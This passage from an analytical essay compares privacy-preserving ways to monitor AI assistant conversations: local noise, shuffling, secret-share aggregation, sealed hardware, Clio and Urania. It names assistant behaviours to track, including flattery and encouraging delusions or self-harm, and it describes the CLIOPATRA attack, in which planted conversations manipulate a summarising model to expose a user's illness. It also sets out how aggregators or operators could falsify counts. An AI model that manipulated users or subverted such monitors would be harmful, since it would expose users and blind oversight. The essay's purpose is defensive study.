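How much users need that extra protection depends on ε. *Learning with Privacy at Scale* gives values of 2 for types of health data, 4 for emojis and battery-draining websites, and 8 for new words and for websites where users want videos to autoplay. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* instead gives 4 for word suggestions and autoplay, with one or two reports a day for each use. At ε = 8, a single report can multiply the odds that a guess about its sender is correct by almost 3,000. Apple points out that many websites share each hash number, which gives users more deniability. Even so, calculation shows that a typical report at ε = 8 narrows 250,000 websites to about 4,700, with a 98% chance that the true one is among them. With values this high, much of the protection depends on trusting Apple to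 keep its promise to discard identifiers, and local noise was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

### From emojis to prompts and emails

The 2017 system mostly counted items from a list, but conversations with an AI are open text. Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes two ways to turn such text into a choice among listed candidates.

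The first covers Genmoji, a feature that draws a custom emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt. Each device adds noise by either answering truthfully or sending a randomly selected answer, which may name another fragment or report no match. Apple sets the amount of noise so that a term becomes visible only if hundreds of people use it. Under the 2017 emoji settings, for example, a million reports give a standard error of 430, so a term used by 50 people would be indistinguishable from noise.

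The second method is for longer text, such as emails. A language model writes many synthetic messages, for example an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30, without seeing any real ones. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a sample of its user's recent emails and picks the closest. Apple learns which synthetic messages devices chose most often and can use those to train or test its models. It can also write variations on them, such as an invitation to play soccer, and run another round.

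Apple is less clear about where the noise is added in this case. The device sends "a signal indicating which of the variants is closest", and the Genmoji systems determine how much noise to use. Apple calls the protections for the two methods very similar, which suggests that the device randomises its choice before sending it. But the description would also fit a system in which devices send their exact choices to a protected aggregator, which adds noise to the totals. That would be central differential privacy, which requires users to trust the aggregator.

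Both methods apply only to people who share device analytics with Apple, and *Apple Intelligence & Privacy* (2025) repeats this condition for any statistics about the content that Apple's AI features process. Apple does not state ε for either method in its description, so their accuracy is hard to calculate.

A monitor could adapt the second method by writing synthetic conversations in which an assistant flatters a user, encourages a delusion or gives sound advice, and having each device report which one is closest to a real conversation from that week. The number of synthetic conversations would hardly affect the error, but even the closest may be a poor match. If an assistant began to misbehave in a way that none of them showed, devices would still pick one, and the new behaviour would add to the count for an old one. The monitor would need a "none of these" option with a cutoff for similarity,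 chosen without seeing the real conversations.

### What a batch of 1,000 reports can measure

Apple uses its methods for product development. *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, the proposal for AI on local hardware, applies local noise to telemetry from AI systems. Each noised report contains one of K topics, and a local aggregator holds the reports until it has at least 1,000.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* sets neither ε nor K, so the following calculation uses example values. For a topic of average size, with a true share of 1/K, the expected share of reports that name it is also 1/K. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

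√((1/K)(1 − 1/K)/1,000) × (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With ten topics and ε = 1 this is 0.0095 × 6.82, or 6.5 percentage points.

| Topics (K) | Average share | Standard error at ε = 1 | Standard error at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 5% | 8.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 1% | 19 points | 0.9 points |

At ε = 1, the collector can barely tell from a batch of 1,000 whether a typical topic out of ten occurs at all, because the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. A batch of that size is therefore far too small to be the unit of analysis unless ε is large. Combining a thousand batches would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points.

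Waiting for 1,000 reports does not necessarily protect a user either, because the reports could all come from one person. The proposal covers single-user personal computers as well as shared office machines, and it randomises each query separately. It assumes 30 queries per person per day, so one person could fill a batch in about five weeks. The same table would then show how accurately the collector could estimate that person's own mix of topics, which is to within about a point at ε = 4. The proposal's privacy budget might prevent this, but its maximum is not specified. For monitoring, it would be safer to collect one report per user per period and draw each batch from many users.

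### Rare events in AlignDP

Rare events are the most likely to identify someone, so *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes handling them separately in language model logs. A value counts as rare if its probability is below a threshold α. The system encodes common values as bits and flips each bit with a fixed probability, as RAPPOR does, but it outputs rare values unaltered. Gaikwad nevertheless claims "effective zero-ε" local privacy for rare values, which would mean that a report revealed nothing.

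The claim contradicts the paper's own definition of local differential privacy, which is the standard condition that no report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another. A report stating a rare value has probability 1 if the user has that value and 0 otherwise, so no finite ε satisfies the condition. The report reveals the rare value with certainty, whereas a report with ε = 0 would reveal nothing about the user's value.

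Gaikwad's argument rests on a different quantity. If μ is the true frequency of a rare value, then in a sample of n users the chance that it appears often enough to look common is at most

exp(−2n(α − μ)²)

This describes the frequency of the value in the sample, not what one report reveals about its sender. It also shrinks as more users join, even though each user's report reveals just as much. The bound is weak even as a statement about the sample. With the paper's default settings of 1,000 users, a threshold of 1% and a frequency of 0.25%, it is exp(−0.1125), or 0.89.

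The notes on the accompanying code describe another version, which releases only counts and bounds for rare events and no figures for individual categories. That could protect users from people who read the published results, but not from a collector that receives the true values. Even if devices sent only the word "rare", the collector would know for certain that the sender had some rare value. In the paper's simulation, each user has ten fields, and by default about 1% of values in a field are rare. If the fields are independent, nearly 10% of users (1 − 0.99¹⁰) would be exposed as having at least one rare value.

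The protection for common values is also weaker than stated. With a flip probability of 25%, Gaikwad's formula gives an ε of 1.1. But if each category has its own bit, the encodings of any two categories differ in two bits, so the correct value is 2.2. Apple's method avoids this mistake by using ε/2 for each position.

A system that monitored AI assistants this way would expose the users with the most to lose, such as someone whose assistant had encouraged self-harm. A sound version would randomise across a single list of rare and common values, so that any report could come from any user. The rare values would then be as noisy as the rest and much harder to measure.

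### Questions chosen in advance

Supporters of local noise can accept all of this and still defend it for tracking a short list of common behaviours in a very large population. But they concede that it measures only the behaviours a monitor chose in advance. If researchers identify a new kind of manipulation in June, they cannot search the reports from January for it, as they could with stored transcripts. They have to write a classifier, send it to users' devices and use more of the privacy budget, and they will never know how common the manipulation was before then. Apple's search for new words eases this limit only for short strings that many people type.

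Local noise also cannot provide real examples. Apple's synthetic emails show which topics are popular, but a model wrote them. AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) interprets the company's request for real audio and text as an admission that Siri AI needs customer data to work well. Monitoring a model differs from training one, but it also requires real text, to interpret the figures. If the estimated share of users whose assistant encouraged a false belief rose from 2% to 3%, the monitor could not open the flagged conversations to check whether the assistant had become worse or the classifier had started to mistake role-play for delusion. It would have to get transcripts from volunteers or the provider.

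## The case for adding noise only to the aggregate

Central differential privacy adds noise once to each total instead of once to each user's report, and at the same ε it gives far more accurate figures. But it has to combine the true answers somewhere before adding the noise. Supporters argue that cryptography or special hardware can protect the answers there, and that adding noise locally to avoid needing this protection loses far too much accuracy.

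For one yes/no behaviour measured across a million users at ε = 1, randomised response gives a standard error of 0.00096. Adding noise only to the total introduces an error of about 1.4 people, or 0.0000014 as a share of a million. Randomised response would need about 460 billion users to match that accuracy.

For a single behaviour, most of this gain makes no practical difference. The users who report in one week are usually a sample of a larger population. For a behaviour with a 2% rate, a million true answers have a sampling error of 0.00014, which is a hundred times the central noise. Switching from local to central noise therefore cuts the overall error only about sevenfold.

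Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *Prochlo*, came to this view after Google had run RAPPOR, Chrome's system for adding noise on each user's device, for three years. They found that RAPPOR could miss a signal shared by up to a million reports out of a billion. Google's developers failed to get useful results in a substantial fraction of cases, partly because of the noise and partly because the monitoring was hard to set up and interpret. *Prochlo* estimates that measuring which of 100 system functions each of 1,000 apps used would require reports from a trillion people.

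### Why central noise is so much smaller

One person can change a count over n people by at most 1. Noise added to the count only has to hide that change, so its size stays fixed as n grows, and dividing by n to get a rate leaves an error of order 1/n. With local noise, every report has its own random error. These errors partly cancel, so their sum grows as √n, and dividing by n leaves an error of order 1/√n.

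With d yes/no features, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of √2 × d/ε on each total, the same as it needs on each report under local privacy. For long lists Gaussian noise, which follows the ordinary bell curve, can be smaller, since it depends on the length of the largest change one person can make, √d. It requires a slightly weaker guarantee with a second parameter, δ: the probability of any result may exceed the e^ε limit by up to δ, which is normally tiny. For ε up to 1, the standard formula gives a total squared error from the noise of

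2 ln(1.25/δ) × d² / (n²ε²)

The local error bound is of order d²/(nε²). The bound for central noise depends on d and ε in the same way, but is smaller by a factor of n divided by a logarithmic term.

The next table applies these formulas to a million users and behaviours with a 2% rate, with ε = 1 for the whole list and δ = 10⁻⁸. It uses Laplace noise for the two shorter lists and Gaussian noise for the longer ones.

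| Features (d) | Central noise | Sampling error | Standard error with local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00014 points | 0.014 points | 0.10 points |
| 10 | 0.0014 points | 0.014 points | 0.31 points |
| 100 | 0.006 points | 0.014 points | 0.97 points |
| 1,000 | 0.019 points | 0.014 points | 3.1 points |

With 1,000 features, central noise and sampling together give a standard error of 0.024 percentage points, so a monitor could still measure a 2% rate precisely. Each user also contributes a full row, so the monitor can count how many users encountered both of two behaviours. *SHIP* (2026) extends this idea by using central differential privacy to release a synthetic table that preserves correlations between attributes.

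### Shuffling noised reports

Shuffling leaves some noise on the device, but much less, and makes up for it by hiding who sent what:

1. The user's software applies randomised response with a local privacy parameter ε₀, and encrypts the report so that only the collector can read it.
2. It sends the encrypted report to a shuffler, which is independent of the collector.
3. The shuffler strips out arrival times and internet addresses, waits for a large batch and puts it in random order.
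4. The collector decrypts the batch and estimates the rates as usual.

For a yes/no question, the collector then learns only how many reports were yes. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved the first general theorem on how much this helps. If everyone uses the same local method with ε₀ below 1/2, and there are at least 1,000 users, the shuffled batch satisfies central differential privacy with

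ε ≤ 12 ε₀ × √(ln(1/δ)/n)

for δ below 1/100. Their bound weakens quickly as ε₀ rises, and with a million users it gives no improvement at all at ε₀ = 4. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, found a much better one:

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) × (8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ)/n) + 8e^ε₀/n))

It holds for ε₀ up to ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))), which is about 8.1 for a million users and δ = 10⁻⁸.

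For the proof, suppose an attacker knows everyone's data except Alice's and wants to know whether her true answer is yes or no. Local privacy limits how much any two people's reports can differ in distribution, so each other user's report can be treated, with probability e^−ε₀, as a clone of Alice's. Each clone is equally likely to match the report she would send if her answer were yes or the one she would send if it were no. At ε₀ = 1, a million users supply about 368,000 clones. The number of "yes" clones varies randomly by about 300 either way, while Alice's own report changes the count by only one.

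Putting a million users and δ = 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives these results:

| Local ε₀ | Central ε after shuffling | Standard error from the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.096 points |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.014 points |
| 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.002 points |

A monitor that accepts a central guarantee of ε = 1 can thus set ε₀ to 7.7. The noise is then about 15 times larger than if a trusted party had added it to the total, but 45 times smaller than local noise at ε = 1, and well below the sampling error. Later work, including *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025), tightens the analysis and would allow slightly less noise for the same guarantee.

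At ε₀ = 7.7, however, each report is true 99.95% of the time. If the shuffler passed reports on with their senders' addresses, users would have almost no deniability. Setting ε₀ to 4 is a reasonable compromise for a million users, because the noise then about equals the sampling error for a behaviour with a 2% rate. Even at that setting, a report with a name attached is true 98% of the time.

The reports must also look alike. If they carry a language code or a software version, shuffling hides each user only among others with the same label. In a group of 10,000, shuffling reduces a local ε₀ of 1 to 0.24 instead of 0.027.

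In Prochlo, the shuffler also discards answers that too few people give. Each report has a "crowd ID", such as an app's name, and the shuffler forwards only reports from crowds above a minimum size, with some randomness in the cutoff. Noise on the device is optional. Google's implementation runs the shuffler on Intel's SGX, a type of trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that runs only verified code and hides its data from the machine's operator. This lets the collector host the shuffler on its own machines. SGX then had only 92 megabytes of private memory, so Bittau and colleagues devised a way to shuffle large batches in small encrypted pieces without revealing the final order.

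### Adding up secret shares

Secure aggregation removes the need for noise on the device. In Prio, a system described by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017), in *Prio*, the device splits each answer into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers. An invented example with two servers and three users, working modulo 101 (so that 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1), goes as follows:

| User | True answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
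|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 82 |
| Total, modulo 101 | 2 | 46 | 57 |

The first share is a random number, and the second is chosen so that the two add up to the true answer modulo 101, so neither server's column alone reveals anything about the answers. The servers publish only their totals, 46 and 57, which add up to 103, or 2 modulo 101. A real system uses a modulus larger than the number of users.

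In this simple form, a single user could ruin the count by sending shares that add up to 50. Prio therefore requires each device to send a proof, also split into shares, that its answer is a 0 or a 1. The servers check the proof together without seeing the answer. This is fast enough for long lists. For a survey of 434 true/false questions, the user's device took 26 milliseconds to compute its submission, and five servers spread around the world processed each submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. A user can still lie by sending a 0 when the true answer is 1, or a 1 when it is 0.

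Prio publishes exact totals, which do not satisfy differential privacy because anyone who knew every answer but one could subtract them from the total to find the last. Each server can instead add its own noise before publishing, which protects users as long as at least one server does so honestly. With two servers, a million users and 434 features at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the combined Gaussian noise would have a standard deviation of about 180 people per total, or 0.018 percentage points. With local noise, the standard error would be 2.0 percentage points.

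Mozilla tested Prio in Nightly, an experimental version of Firefox, alongside its ordinary data collection. According to Stanford Engineering, the test gathered over 3 million values in six weeks, and the two systems' results matched exactly after the team fixed one glitch. In *Built for Privacy* (2023), Mozilla announced a partnership with Divvi Up, a service run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group. According to Divvi Up, one share of each Firefox measurement goes to its own server and the other to Mozilla's, and Mozilla combines the two partial sums.

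*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026) specifies Prio3, the successor to the original design. The specification was on its twentieth draft in June 2026 and was not yet a standard. ISRG, Cloudflare and Mozilla are developing the protocol that carries the shares, according to Divvi Up's *A privacy respecting telemetry service*.

Shuffling and secure aggregation both leave the classifier on the user's device, so it has to be small enough to run there, and the monitor must send out new software to ask a new question. Moving the classifier to a protected server avoids both problems, but the text then has to be sent to that server.

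### Reading transcripts inside sealed hardware

Google took this step in its Recorder app for Pixel phones, which transcribes and summarises speech. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, announced the system in October 2025. It had already been in use, and covers a subset of transcripts from users who had turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". The process runs as follows:

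1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs allowed to process it and privacy settings such as ε. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the code of the service that manages the keys.
2. The key service runs in a TEE. It releases decryption keys only to programs that match the policy and are themselves running in TEEs.
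3. Inside a TEE, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads the transcript and assigns it to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. It handles one upload at a time, and the software resets it before the next.
4. Another program limits how much each upload can add to the totals, sums the results and adds noise.
5. Google receives only the noised histogram, which in Recorder's published example has a user-level ε of 1.

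Google's developers can also have a model inside the TEE grade the summaries that Recorder writes, which is close to the monitoring an AI assistant would need. Lagzdin and Ramage give "is the user frustrated?" as another possible question. Developers could ask "did the assistant encourage a false belief?" in the same way, but the results would include whatever errors a model of that size makes.

Developers can change the question they ask the model because the noise depends only on how much one upload can alter the totals. Suppose a developer asks whether a transcript mentions a particular person by name. Whatever the model answers, the upload adds at most 1 to the count, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 hides that contribution equally well whether the question is about a person or the weather. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights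 into GenAI use*, therefore leave the prompt out of the access policy. The policy fixes the aggregation program, ε and δ, and how often the system may use an upload. The model must also process each upload separately. If it retained information from one user's transcript while classifying another's, one person could affect many answers and the noise would be too small.

A monitor can word its questions freely, but it can ask only a limited number of them. Every released histogram uses some of the privacy budget, and in the example policy each upload can contribute to only one result. The encryption keys also expire, so a monitor that learned of a new kind of manipulation could look for it in new uploads without updating anyone's phone, but not in uploads from months before. It could also ask whether flagged conversations in the next batch were role-play, though it still could not read them.

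Cheu and colleagues state that the system protects each upload, so the guarantee is user-level for a week only if the phone uploads once that week. With five uploads, the total ε is 5. The researchers plan to attach an encrypted identifier so that the server can group a user's uploads before adding noise.

The other limit is computing power. Google engineer Rakshita Tandon said in a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, that production batches hold up to about 100,000 inputs, all processed on ordinary CPUs. Google plans to use faster chips and models with more than 20 billion parameters. 100,000 users are already enough to measure a behaviour with a 2% rate to a standard error of 0.044 percentage points, nearly all of it from sampling. With local noise at ε = 1, the same accuracy on one feature would take about 4.8 million users. Differential privacy can also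 be applied to outputs other than histograms, as *Urania* (2025) does with written summaries of chatbot use like those Anthropic's Clio system produces.

### What users still have to trust

The most obvious objection to Google's system is that the raw text leaves the phone. This is a real loss for Recorder, which can transcribe speech on the device, and encryption does not fully make up for it. Someone who copied the encrypted uploads could read them if the keys ever leaked, whereas a locally noised answer stays noisy permanently. The key service erases old keys, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify that uploads expire on time. The objection is weaker for a cloud assistant, whose provider has to process the text anyway. In that case, the sealed hardware would mainly limit what the provider can do with the text afterwards.

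The hardware has weaknesses. Tandon's slides qualify its confidentiality with the footnote "With known attacks on current hardware". An operator might also learn something from the length of encrypted files, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use, and Google's system does not yet protect against these side channels. The system also assumes that the chip's maker does not collude with the operator. Supporters can reply that an operator would have to attack its own machines to read a transcript, when otherwise it could simply query a database. That is a large improvement, but it depends on how much money and effort an attack would take, which ε does not measure.

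If all the servers holding secret shares collude, they can pool the shares and recover every user's exact answers. Users then lose even the weak deniability they would keep with a shuffled report. One honest server is enough to prevent this, so who runs the servers matters more than how many there are. Mozilla (2019) said it would need an independent third party to run one of the servers before using Prio in production, and ISRG now fills that role.

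Prio guarantees correct totals only if every server is honest. If an AI provider ran one server and a regulator ran the other, neither could read users' answers alone, but the provider could lower the published count of bad responses by 10,000 by subtracting 10,000 from its partial sum. The proofs would not reveal this, because they check users' submissions and not the servers' arithmetic. A regulator and an independent nonprofit would be a safer pair to run the servers.

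An operator can also invent users. If 999,999 of a million submissions are its own fakes, it can subtract them from an exact total and read the remaining person's answer. In a shuffled batch, it can pick out the one real report, which then has only its local ε₀ for protection. Noise on the total still protects that person, provided that every other output is private as well. Cheu and colleagues give an example of an output that is easy to overlook. Their system limits how many categories an upload may count towards, based on the 83rd percentile among uploads. If the system calculated that percentile exactly, an operator could surround Alice's upload with 82 fakes that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd percentile would then be Alice's own number, and would show whether she had a second, embarrassing category. The system therefore calculates the percentile with differential privacy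 too.

Finally, few users will ever read the code, but not all of them need to. Phones check the public log automatically, and they all rely on the same log, so Google cannot quietly give one group of users a different program. A single outside expert who finds a fault can also warn everyone. But the log shows only which code ran. If the program that adds the noise had a subtle error, the automatic checks would still pass, and someone competent would have to find it. Local noise carries the same risk, since it also depends on software that few users inspect.

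## The case for analysing transcripts the provider already holds

The provider of a cloud assistant usually keeps its users' conversations for some time. Supporters of analysing these stored conversations argue that a fixed list of questions, however accurate the answers, will miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. They agree that staff should not browse private conversations, but say a language model can read the text and pass on only descriptions of large groups of conversations. Anthropic has used such a system, called Clio, for research and safety work.

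### Behaviours nobody listed in advance

A list of behaviours to look for contains only what the people who wrote it expected. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about tests before release, but it applies equally to a list of features computed on users' phones. Google's system for Recorder lets developers reword their questions after deployment, but they can still ask only about behaviours someone has thought of.

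Some abuse is also visible only across multiple conversations. In one of Clio's cases, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. A classifier that scored one conversation at a time would have rated each of these as harmless, so the average score would not have revealed the abuse, even without privacy noise.

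Providers also have to act against particular accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. A provider can't work out which accounts to ban from an estimate that 2% of users are misusing a model.

### How Clio works

Clio turns a sample of conversations into a set of described groups:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions are to leave out private information. Each answer is called a facet. Software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns, without a model.
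2. An embedding model converts one of the written facets into numbers, as in Apple's method for emails.
3. A standard method called k-means groups the conversations whose numbers are close together.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. A model reads a sample of the facets in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again leaving out private information.
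6. Another model checks the summaries for private information, and Clio removes the clusters that fail.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which an analyst can explore on a map. The analyst can look for clusters that are growing quickly or score high for concerning content, but does not see any conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Clio relies on several imperfect safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The researchers did not attempt a formal privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is hard to apply to free text.

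### What Clio found, and with which safeguards

Anthropic also used Clio to find a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. It ran Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections, and after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. The election runs found various harmless uses and some clusters that needed a closer look. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, which its rules prohibit.

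Tamkin and colleagues also checked Anthropic's own safety classifiers by having a model rate how concerning each conversation was and looking for clusters where the ratings and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Noised averages alone would not have been enough to diagnose these errors.

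However, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy safeguards for safety work. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can then read flagged conversations. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees have no access to raw conversations, but the promise covers only aggregate insights, not safety investigations. The evidence that Clio protects privacy therefore doesn't come from the configuration that caught the coordinated accounts. For safety work, supporters can claim only that fewer people read fewer conversations with Clio.

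The most recent safety use, in August 2026, did start from the protected configuration. By then Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design their own studies, as its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes. The groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Some clusters described violations of Anthropic's policies, and the company routinely shares such aggregated data with its safety team.

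Clusters are much less useful for measuring how common a behaviour is. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will always find one. The descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so agreement with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". The published accuracy figures cover only topics, not judgements about how the model behaved. Anthropic recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring prevalence.

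This is a large concession for anyone who wants to track a rate from one model version to the next. Clustering can suggest which behaviours to list, but the monitor still needs the list, and could then measure those behaviours with either local or central noise. Clustering is also poor at finding very rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

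In the protected configuration, the outside researchers also lost one of the main advantages of having the text, because they could not open a conversation to check a surprising result. This made badly worded questions hard to detect. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

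### Can a summary expose someone?

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests how easily cluster summaries can leak identifying details. It plants made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in synthetic conversations, then searches the published summaries for exact copies. Mehta used 3,000 conversations, each with a 60% chance of containing planted strings. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared, because each summary quoted very little.

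Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. But the deletion rules included patterns for the planted strings, which makes the zero less reassuring. The test would also have missed a paraphrase such as "a developer in a small town who has just sold a company". Mehta's simple pipeline quotes users, which Clio's prompts try to prevent, so the 50 leaking clusters are evidence against quoting rather than against Clio.

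In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. (Kairouz is also an author of *Urania*, a rival system with a formal guarantee.) Their hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness from the published summaries. The attacker can't see any conversations but can add some, written to join the cluster containing that person's conversation and manipulate the model that summarises it. The researchers repeated the attack for 100 synthetic medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from WildChat.

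With Claude models running the pipeline, the attacker named the right illness in 39% of cases. A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right in 22%. These figures understate the problem, because a successful attacker knows it has succeeded. When the attacker answered only if a summary clearly matched the target, it answered in 17 of the 100 cases and was right every time. With the weakest set of models, from the Qwen family, it answered in 65 cases and was right in 98% of them.

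More conversations made the attack harder. An attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the illness in 26 of 100 cases when there were 1,000 conversations, but in only two of 100 when there were 100,000. Those two people would still have had their illness exposed with near certainty, and an average over all users would hide that.

Across four families of models, the attack succeeded on 163 clusters, and the model that runs Clio's final privacy check flagged none of them as a violation. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, often on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness are generic details. These details are not generic to a reader who already knows a person of that age with those symptoms, and no automated check of a summary can tell what its readers already know.

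When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described possible defences such as better filtering. It responded more fully in August 2026, arguing that an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the research question or the study's dates, and that enough of them would have to survive random sampling and then pass both automated and human review. Anthropic considers this possible but far too difficult for the reward.

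Sampling is probably the best part of that answer. If a hypothetical study drew 250,000 conversations from 250 million, the target's own conversation would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, and planting more conversations would not improve it. An attacker willing to expose any one of several thousand people would have better odds, although Annamalai and colleagues tested only one target at a time. They reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance, and that criminals already send AI systems large amounts of automated traffic.

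Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify people from the clusters the company was about to publish. They identified no one, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is decent evidence that the published clusters were safe against someone who only reads them. But the clusters were finished before the auditors saw them, so the auditors could not test what happens when an attacker plants conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, which would force an attacker to use more accounts but would not rule out the attack.

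### Summaries with a formal guarantee

*Urania*, which Google researchers introduced in 2025, applies central differential privacy to the kind of analysis that Clio does, so its guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote every conversation but one. It works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and an embedding model converts the summary into numbers.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the centres of the clusters, with enough noise that no single conversation can affect them much. The system then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
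3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
5. A model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never receives a conversation, so an instruction planted in one can't reach it. In step 4, a planted conversation can at most add one to the counts of five listed words. The word list can also come from the private conversations, if the system keeps only words whose noised counts pass a threshold.

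The total ε is the sum of the values for clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts, plus any used to choose the keyword list. The researchers compared the results with those of a simplified copy of Clio, and measured the share of its topics that still appeared. In the next table, the totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list:

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topics preserved |
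|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | None | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Most of the topics are therefore lost well before ε falls to 1, the value used for most of the earlier calculations. *Urania* attributes much of the loss to the private clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the loosest privacy setting and only 300 at the strictest. Some of the noisy cluster centres were so far from any real conversation that none were assigned to them.

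Noise in the keyword counts adds to the problem. One conversation can change five counts, so at ε = 1 each count needs Laplace noise of scale 5, with a standard deviation of about 7. The largest of 200 such noise values is typically about 5 × ln(100), or 23. A keyword that fits only ten conversations in a cluster can therefore easily rank below one that fits none.

The remaining summaries are also vaguer. In one example, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private system filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language models acting as judges still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence of quality, because when they scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5.

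The researchers also ran a membership test, which measures whether the output reveals that a particular conversation was in the data. Each of the 200 runs used 100 synthetic conversations, and in half of the runs one of them was a sensitive medical conversation. A simple detector searched the output for a summary resembling the medical conversation. It scored 0.53 for the private system and 0.58 for the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

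This difference could easily be due to chance, because with 100 runs of each kind, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The private system also ran at ε = 21, which is practically no privacy guarantee, since it allows a result to be up to 1.3 billion times as likely with the sensitive conversation as without it.

The attack by Annamalai and colleagues was a harder test. Against a version of *Urania* at ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, depending on the models. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% were correct, and against Clio in the same comparison, all of them were. Noise can evidently confuse a real attacker even when the formal guarantee promises almost no protection, because the attacker can no longer tell a true illness from a random keyword. But this kind of protection has to be tested against each attack, and a formal guarantee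 is meant to make that testing unnecessary.

### Private summaries of image requests

Google has since used the method on a much larger scale and with a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to create or edit images in early 2026. The team described about 800 clusters and measured 21 yes/no features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting, without looking at any images or individual prompts. The published results have a total ε of at most 0.04, so no single conversation could make any result more than about 1.04 times as likely.

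Random sampling may explain part of this very low figure. If each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of inclusion, a standard formula turns an ε of 3.7 for the sampled conversations into

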